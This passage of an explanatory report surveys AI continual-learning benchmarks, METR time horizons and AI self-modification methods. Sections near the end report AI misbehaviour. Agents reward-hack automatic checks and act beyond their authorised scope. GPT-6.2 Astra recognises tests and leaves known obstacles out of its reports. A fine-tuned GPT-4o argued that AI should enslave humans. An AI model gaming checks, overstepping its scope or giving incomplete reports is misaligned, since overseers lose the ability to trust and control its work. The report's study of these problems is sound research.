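| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0 | Not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE | Not tested | 8.6% |

The 25.4% gain was the highest of the twelve systems, which also included versions with Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory. The results clearly support this for the notepad and for ACE, which was also the most expensive system at about $63 a run. But Mem0 had practically the same gain as the full history with the same model, although Mem0's total reward was lower.

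Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, runs a live leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, with slightly different figures. On 25 November 2026, the best gain was 24.1%, achieved by both the full history and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 22.4% and the full history 18.9%. The leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and no later models, so it cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 learns better.

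The systems often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. The researchers measured retention as the gain on the first problem after a change, and adaptation as the gain on the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less, so the notepad's poor average doesn't reflect how well it preserved old lessons. GPT-5.4 with the full history retained almost nothing and gained mainly by repeating similar problems.

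None of the twelve systems changed its weights. The benchmark has no published human score, so 25.4% does not mean the systems learned a quarter of what a person would.

### Experience that gets in the way

Saved text can cause its own form of interference. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds and save instructions that had passed a test. Instructions from one family of tasks could make the agent worse at another. Across 27 comparisons, an agent given only instructions from the relevant family had an average score 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that saved nothing, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no memory.

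The order and similarity of tasks matter when measuring learning. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. In the first, the researchers designed later tasks so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful again. The second kind didn't guarantee this. The first kind showed the differences between memory designs much more clearly. On the second kind and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm.

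Continual Learning Bench resembles the connected sequences, since every task has a common structure to find. Its gains may therefore be larger than an agent would achieve in a real job where one day's work has little to do with the next. AGENTCL also tests only saved memory, so it doesn't show whether changing the weights would cause less interference.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer models on building models for prediction problems, a job that matters for AI development. The five agents usually had 30 minutes per problem. Each agent worked through sequences of related problems twice, once keeping its conversation and files between problems and once starting fresh on each one. The researchers measured how good the final solution was and how quickly the agent improved. They measured speed by averaging the best score so far over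 the whole time limit, so an early success counted for more than a late one.

| Agent's model | Gain in speed measure, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 |

All five agents did better early on when they had experience from earlier problems. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they scored an average of 24 points higher than when they started fresh. By the end, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse on average than when they started fresh. Qin and colleagues also tried giving agents only the written insights from earlier problems. The insights changed how agents began and searched but didn't consistently improve the result.

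The head start is useful because computer time costs money, but a researcher who had done several similar projects should also reach better solutions. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger than for any single result, because the researchers ran most comparisons only once. Some problems may also have left little to improve after half an hour.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on tasks closer to office work. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Agents keep their notes and skills, but their weights stay fixed. The best performer, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second chance after each failure.

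These scores are lower than the agent's success rate on the assignments it attempted. If it had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, it would finish about 24% (0.75⁵) of the sequences and pass about 46% of all assignments, both close to the actual figures. An agent could therefore get these scores without getting better or worse along the way.

### Earthborne Rangers

Epoch's Earthborne Rangers benchmark gives agents repeated practice at one difficult task. Earthborne Rangers is a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Agents replay the first five days of its campaign, taking notes between attempts. They can complete up to 21 objectives, and only the last few playthroughs count towards the score.

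On 1 July 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI models learned almost nothing from playing a game repeatedly. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player completes. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier only because they started at a higher level.

The agents kept making the same basic mistakes. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert suffers about 0.6 fatigue per round, which leaves around 15 rounds a day. Random play causes 3.5 per round, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day. The agents also tried too few decks. Players can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, yet most agents spent at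 least half of their practice on a single type.

An experienced player's strategy guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more. The models therefore had trouble both working out good advice and following it.

At the end of July, the auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed the benchmark under contract to Epoch AI. Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the auditors praised the game but thought the set-up might hold back learning. Agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors recommended forcing agents to reorganise their notes, warning them before compaction, and allowing many more playthroughs.

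Epoch declined to force the reorganisation or give warnings, because it wants to measure how well a model handles its own notes. It had tried 18 playthroughs per run but stopped in September because the extra practice made little difference. It had also begun comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, in which agents had no time to learn. The difference in score, which measures learning, was indistinguishable from zero or negative at the time of the audit.

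From mid-July to mid-August, Epoch also tested people through a text interface that gave them nearly the same information as the agents. It recruited 15 participants with varying experience of the game from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives. The group was small and probably unusually motivated, so the top score is more informative than the average.

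The results then changed abruptly with GPT-6 Astra, which achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the benchmark's designers. The best human player had used the same card. Other models had too, but they hadn't discovered its full potential. Epoch banned the card in September because it let a player avoid much of the game, and reran Astra and three other recent models without it.

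The ban makes the test a better measure of broad playing skill, but finding the trick was an achievement, since people also learn jobs partly by noticing shortcuts. The high score alone doesn't prove that Astra learned from practice, because it might have identified the card's value early.

By October, there was direct evidence of learning. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other frontier models achieved between two and three more. The Opus 5.5 figure is the highest of several noisy results from different experimental settings, so it may overstate the model's usual gain. Still, the increase in gains from roughly zero to between two and five objectives in about three months is substantial. Epoch also found that more capable models took better notes. Since Astra's release, frontier models have on average outperformed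 the median human and have occasionally matched the best human.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, tests faster learning. An agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. This is a weaker sense of the term than lasting improvement over many tasks, since each game is short and self-contained.

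In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harnesses used. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used OpenAI's compaction for longer games.

The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. Comparing the same setting in both harnesses isolates the effect of memory better.

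| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Without its earlier reasoning, Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes at each step. More reasoning helped, but even at the maximum setting it remained 36 points behind. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it needed hardly any extra reasoning. When it solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

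ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Astra's higher score, with the Provider Adapter, is a better guide to how it performs in a product with those tools. The lower score shows how much a model can lose when it has to condense its understanding into notes, even when it writes the notes itself.

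Astra also learned from few moves. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. These people came from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected humans to keep their lead on this measure for longer. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so Astra could write down a rule and rely on it. In a real job the goal may change, such as when a client wants something different the next month.

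### Whether the weights have to change

Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to AI replacing workers. He had tried to use models for routine work on his podcast and found that he couldn't coach them as he would an employee. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He thought people were valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from small failures.

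Dario Amodei, by contrast, told Patel in February 2026 that the lack of continual learning might not be an obstacle. He thought broad training could give a model most of what a person learns on the job, and a long context window could supply the rest. A million tokens already amounts to days of human reading, and he saw lengthening the window as mainly an engineering problem. He also thought it quite possible that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

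The two men disagree partly about how much of a job a worker has to learn by doing it. If a model already drafts contracts better than most lawyers, it may need only a page about one client's preferences. But if the job depends on habits that nobody in the office has written down, the model would have to discover them, because general training won't include them.

The results since the summer support Amodei on short tasks. Astra mastered new games with fixed weights, and Opus 5.5 improved at Earthborne Rangers by taking notes. In Continual Learning Bench, simply keeping the history worked at least as well as more elaborate memory. But models learned very little on half of that benchmark's tasks, and experience made the research agents faster without improving their final solutions. A million tokens covers only about a week of full-time reading, while Patel was describing what an employee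 learns over months.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for changing the weights. It argues that notes and searchable stores are only lookup. A system that retrieves old cases can handle a new case only if it resembles a stored one, whereas a model can use knowledge in its weights to apply an abstract rule to a case unlike any it has seen.

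This distinction is overstated for lessons that can be put into words. A model that reads the note "this client never accepts automatic renewal" and understands contracts can apply it to contracts that look nothing like the one that prompted it. In its notes on ARC-AGI-3, Astra likewise recorded rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. The argument is more convincing for a skill like an experienced auditor's ability to spot suspicious entries, because finding the right hundred cases among thousands already requires some of that skill. Even then, a mistaken lesson is harder to remove from the weights than from a note, since the training that removes it may cause further forgetting.

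As of late 2026, frontier models therefore learn from experience only partly, through their context and saved text. Deployed general models make no lasting updates to their weights during ordinary use. In December 2025, Patel predicted that developers would release early forms of continual learning in 2026 but might need another five to ten years to match how people learn on the job. He expected steady progress instead of a single breakthrough, much as in-context learning had improved over several years.

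A fair test of the dispute would give two copies of one frontier model the same months of work, with one copy keeping notes and the other updating its weights. It would then evaluate both copies on new cases and on their old skills. Fallah and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on a single task, and updating the weights worked better.

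## Long tasks without human help

Sotala's list of digital advantages includes freedom from boredom and fatigue. An agent uses the same weights in its fifteenth hour of work as in its first, and a harness can keep it running overnight. This only helps if the agent can work that long without making a mistake that ruins the job.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most published time horizons come from METR. Its results page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method:

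1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task about six times, within limits on time and tokens. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
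4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

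*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed on about 60% of attempts at six-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks.

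A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

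METR also requires each task to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or copies of a model, could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

### The results so far

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
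|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |
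| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Different set of tasks |

The first five results come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which introduced a set of 228 tasks in January. By then, the longest time horizon among frontier models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

These five results predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks are much shorter than the horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

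### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. To find the task length at which a model starts failing half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and the set has few of these for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

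With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on results from shorter ones. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its real performance, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few real failures on these short tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

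Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough, and METR thinks about a fifth of them are off by more than a factor of four. One attempt to adjust for this lowered the original horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the adjustment very uncertain.

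All these values are within the published interval for Opus 4.6, about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also didn't take the 12-hour figure literally in her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved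 through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the doublings in that period probably represent less progress than those since.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new results with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand and rounded. Because the tasks have changed, the difference between 16 hours and a week can't be read as six months of progress.

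### How errors accumulate

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but had trouble stringing many steps together. This is hard because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

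| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the tasks it can finish half the time become ten times as long. Time horizons can therefore grow very quickly while scores on short questions barely change.

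The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t would then be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. This falls to 80% at t = ln 1.25/λ and to 50% at t = ln 2/λ, so the 80% horizon should always be ln 1.25/ln 2, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

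If Claude Mythos Preview failed at a constant rate, its 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the prediction and the gap may both be larger. The gap is greater for Opus 4.6, where a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 3 hours 50 minutes and METR's figures imply 1 hour 10 minutes.

Assuming a constant failure rate therefore overstates agents' reliability on shorter tasks. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, either always succeeded or always failed on many tasks. Some short tasks would then be beyond an agent's ability, while some long ones would be easy for it. Errors in the human completion times also lower the 80% horizon. METR very tentatively estimates this effect at about 20%, and correcting for it would raise the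 Mythos figure to only about 3 hours 45 minutes.

### Recovery from errors

In the chain-of-steps model, a single error is fatal, but an agent that sees its code crash can fix the code. Suppose the agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the chance of success rises from 37% without repairs to 61% if the agent repairs half its errors and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing nine in ten errors can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete as much as a tenfold drop in the error rate.

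*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The paper doesn't say how much each contributed.

To recover from an error, an agent must notice it while it can still be undone. A compiler reports many programming mistakes immediately, but no error message appears when an agent misunderstands what a client wants, and every later step may build on that mistake. The agent also needs to remember what it has already tried, which compaction can erase. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

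### Long tasks outside METR's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute tests agents on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step had the same, independent chance of success, a 30% completion rate would correspond to about 96% success per step. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the network had no active defenders.

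OpenAI's figures on its own research are closer to everyday work. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks there that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimated how often agents succeed entirely on their own:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
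|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's caution that staff may have started giving agents different work as the models improved, which could explain part of the gain since March.

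These results are also evidence against a constant failure rate over the course of a task. If doubling a task's length only doubled the number of chances to fail, the October success rate on the longer tasks would be about 21% (0.46²) instead of 35%. Whether the agent can do a particular task at all seems to matter more than the task's length.

On this work, agents in October succeeded half the time on tasks of about two or three hours, well short of the working week reported for Astra on METR's tests. Naam makes the same comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents reach that rate on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and a general index of model ability are 41 and 33 times as long.

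Part of this gap arises because METR's contractors start each task with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. At that limit, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI shrinks to about threefold. That is still too large for an employer to use METR's horizon to decide how long an agent can work unsupervised on the employer's own projects.

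### Clean tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to provide much evidence about real work. He points to differences that METR's own researchers listed. Software scores every task, which rules out open-ended work that calls for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else and seldom has to conserve scarce resources. Its mistakes usually do no lasting harm, so recovering from them is easier than in many jobs.

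METR agrees with much of this. It says on its results page that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of the tests was less reliable.

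The November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models cannot easily practise either task with automatic scores.

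The objection shows that METR's figures in hours don't apply directly to ordinary jobs, but the growth could still be real. OpenAI's agents also doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, even if a change in the choice of tasks explains some of the increase.

### A 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, because unreliability is the main problem with these models. When commentators worried in May that Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's tests, he replied that the tests were still hard enough if the required success rate was 80%, and harder at 95%.

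METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizon, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation can't replace that measurement, because the estimate depends too much on the assumed curve. For Opus 4.6, extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about 10 minutes.

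Marcus is right that the headline figure doesn't measure reliability. How much this matters depends on how much work a failure causes. If a reliable automatic check catches the failure, the user can run the agent again. If the user has to read 10,000 lines of code to find out whether an attempt worked, even a 20% failure rate may cancel out the time saved. Such a user also can't tell from a similar growth rate when the agent will be good enough.

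### Cheating on the score

Reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check without doing the task, inflates time horizons if nobody catches it. METR uses language models and keyword and manual searches to find suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and correct the scores.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that a May 2026 METR study judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. At that rate, an agent that seemed to pass half of such tasks would really have passed at most 42%. METR's review should remove the cases it finds before METR publishes a time horizon, so the remaining error depends on how many the review misses. The finding matters more for users who rely on an automatic check and have no reviewers.

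### Staying within the assigned task

An agent can also complete a task correctly but do something its user never authorised along the way, such as reading private files or contacting an outside system. Automatic scoring of the final result may not count this as a failure. But if someone has to watch every action to prevent it, the agent still needs human help.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to overstep. At the rates that Anthropic's internal monitor recorded in August, a 16-hour run involves about 720 decisions. If blocked decisions were spread evenly, about 1.5% of such runs would contain one. Some blocked actions were probably harmless, but a company running thousands of agents at once would still see many cases of overstepping.

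In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the income from a finished model, at least for a time, which suggests that it didn't consider outside controls a sufficient remedy.

In November, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agent work, but this doesn't show how it compares with the shelved version. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

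GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. After a job that takes many hours, a user often has little besides the report to judge the work by. If the report doesn't mention that the agent couldn't get one part working, the user may build on that part before discovering the fault.

Early users had a related complaint. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what the user wants and does more than the task requires. He found most of the feedback negative, though a commentator's collection of reactions cannot show how often the model makes these mistakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company needed to do more to make the new models pleasant to work with.

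As of late 2026, the ability to complete long tasks alone is therefore a partial advantage. Frontier agents can finish many well-specified software jobs that would take a person a day or more, but in OpenAI's measurements of everyday research tasks, they still usually failed at those that would take a person half a day.

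## Self-improvement and self-modification

An agent that can work alone for a day could use that time to improve AI systems. Sotala and Bostrom both expected digital minds to redesign themselves, but their lists group together four kinds of change: a model gaining tools, a developer editing its weights, someone improving the harness around it, and the model helping to build its successor.

| Change | What it alters | What it leaves alone |
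|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool | What the model can look up, calculate or operate | The weights |
| Editing the weights | The model's behaviour wherever those weights matter | The structure of the network |
| Improving the harness | Instructions, notes, tools and the order of work | The weights |
| Building a successor | Potentially the whole system | The model that did the work |

### Tools as added modules

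Sotala imagined new mental modules for particular subjects, and tools now serve part of that purpose. The harness puts each tool's name, description and required inputs in the context window. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The harness detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, where the model reads it like any other text.

A model that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers one token at a time can easily get a digit wrong, but it can write and run a one-line program that gives the exact answer. Tools also supply information that cannot be in the weights, such as this morning's share prices. This is why Claude Mythos Preview did better on Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without them. A model that can run code can also write a new tool and save it for later instances to use.

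A tool is less closely connected to a model than a new part would be to a brain, because the model has to identify when it needs the tool, send the right request and interpret the result. Tools can also introduce errors, as the order of search results did in Xiao and Yu's experiment. People can use calculators and search engines too, so the model's advantage is mainly that it can use many tools quickly without long practice. This advantage exists as of late 2026, because deployed models routinely use tools and get better results with them.

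### Fine-tuning and direct edits

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital that wants summaries in its own style could collect several thousand patient notes with good summaries. The training program would then adjust the model's weights to make such summaries more likely. This works without anyone knowing what any particular weight does, but without that knowledge it is hard to predict what else the change will affect.

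Direct weight editing aims to change a single fact in a model. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a well-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the numbers that represented the Space Needle. Then they restored the original internal values one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". The most important values were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

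ROME treats a table of weights W in one of those layers as a lookup system. Multiplying W by a list of numbers k, which identifies the subject, gives another list that carries what the model knows about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the method finds a list v that leads to the answer "Rome" and replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ/(uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Here C summarises the lists that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject, with list j, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (uᵀj)/(uᵀk). The change is small if j has little in common with k, but it is rarely zero, so most edits disturb other facts slightly.

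These disturbances add up. Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied ROME and a related method to two older open models, making one edit after another. The models gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then suddenly collapsed, sometimes because of a single edit. Edits also often fail to update facts that should follow from them. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still name France as its country.

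### A side effect of fine-tuning

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found a stranger side effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers were violent or argued that AI should enslave humans.

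The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. A control model was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user asked for the code for a security class. It showed almost no change, so the code alone did not cause the problem. The most likely explanation is that training on covert sabotage strengthened a general tendency to harm the user, which then appeared in unrelated conversations.

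OpenAI researchers later found that further fine-tuning on about 120 good examples could reverse the effect. A developer who notices the damage can therefore repair it, but one who tests the new model only on code might never notice.

A model can also help edit its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and write its own training examples from it. A program then fine-tuned the model on these examples. Reinforcement learning rewarded examples that helped the model later answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Accuracy reached 47%, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But the model forgot earlier passages as it learned more of them.

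As of late 2026, weight editing is a partial advantage. Developers regularly improve models by fine-tuning them, but people have to choose the goal and test the model for damage. Deployed general models do not direct this kind of editing themselves.

### AlphaEvolve

A fixed model can still improve the programs around it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, combines Gemini models with an evolutionary search. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

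1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores in a prompt and asks Gemini for changes to the parent. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. It applies each change and runs the scoring function, starting with easy tests so that poor versions fail cheaply.
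4. It adds promising versions to the database, which keeps several populations apart so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches.

In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The saving matters more for larger matrices, because the method can split a large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, then split each block in the same way. For n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.793 instead of n^2.807. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

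Some of AlphaEvolve's results helped Google build AI. A new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A better way to divide up one calculation made it 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of its own successors. But a 1% gain is far too small to keep this self-improvement going, and people chose which calculation to improve.

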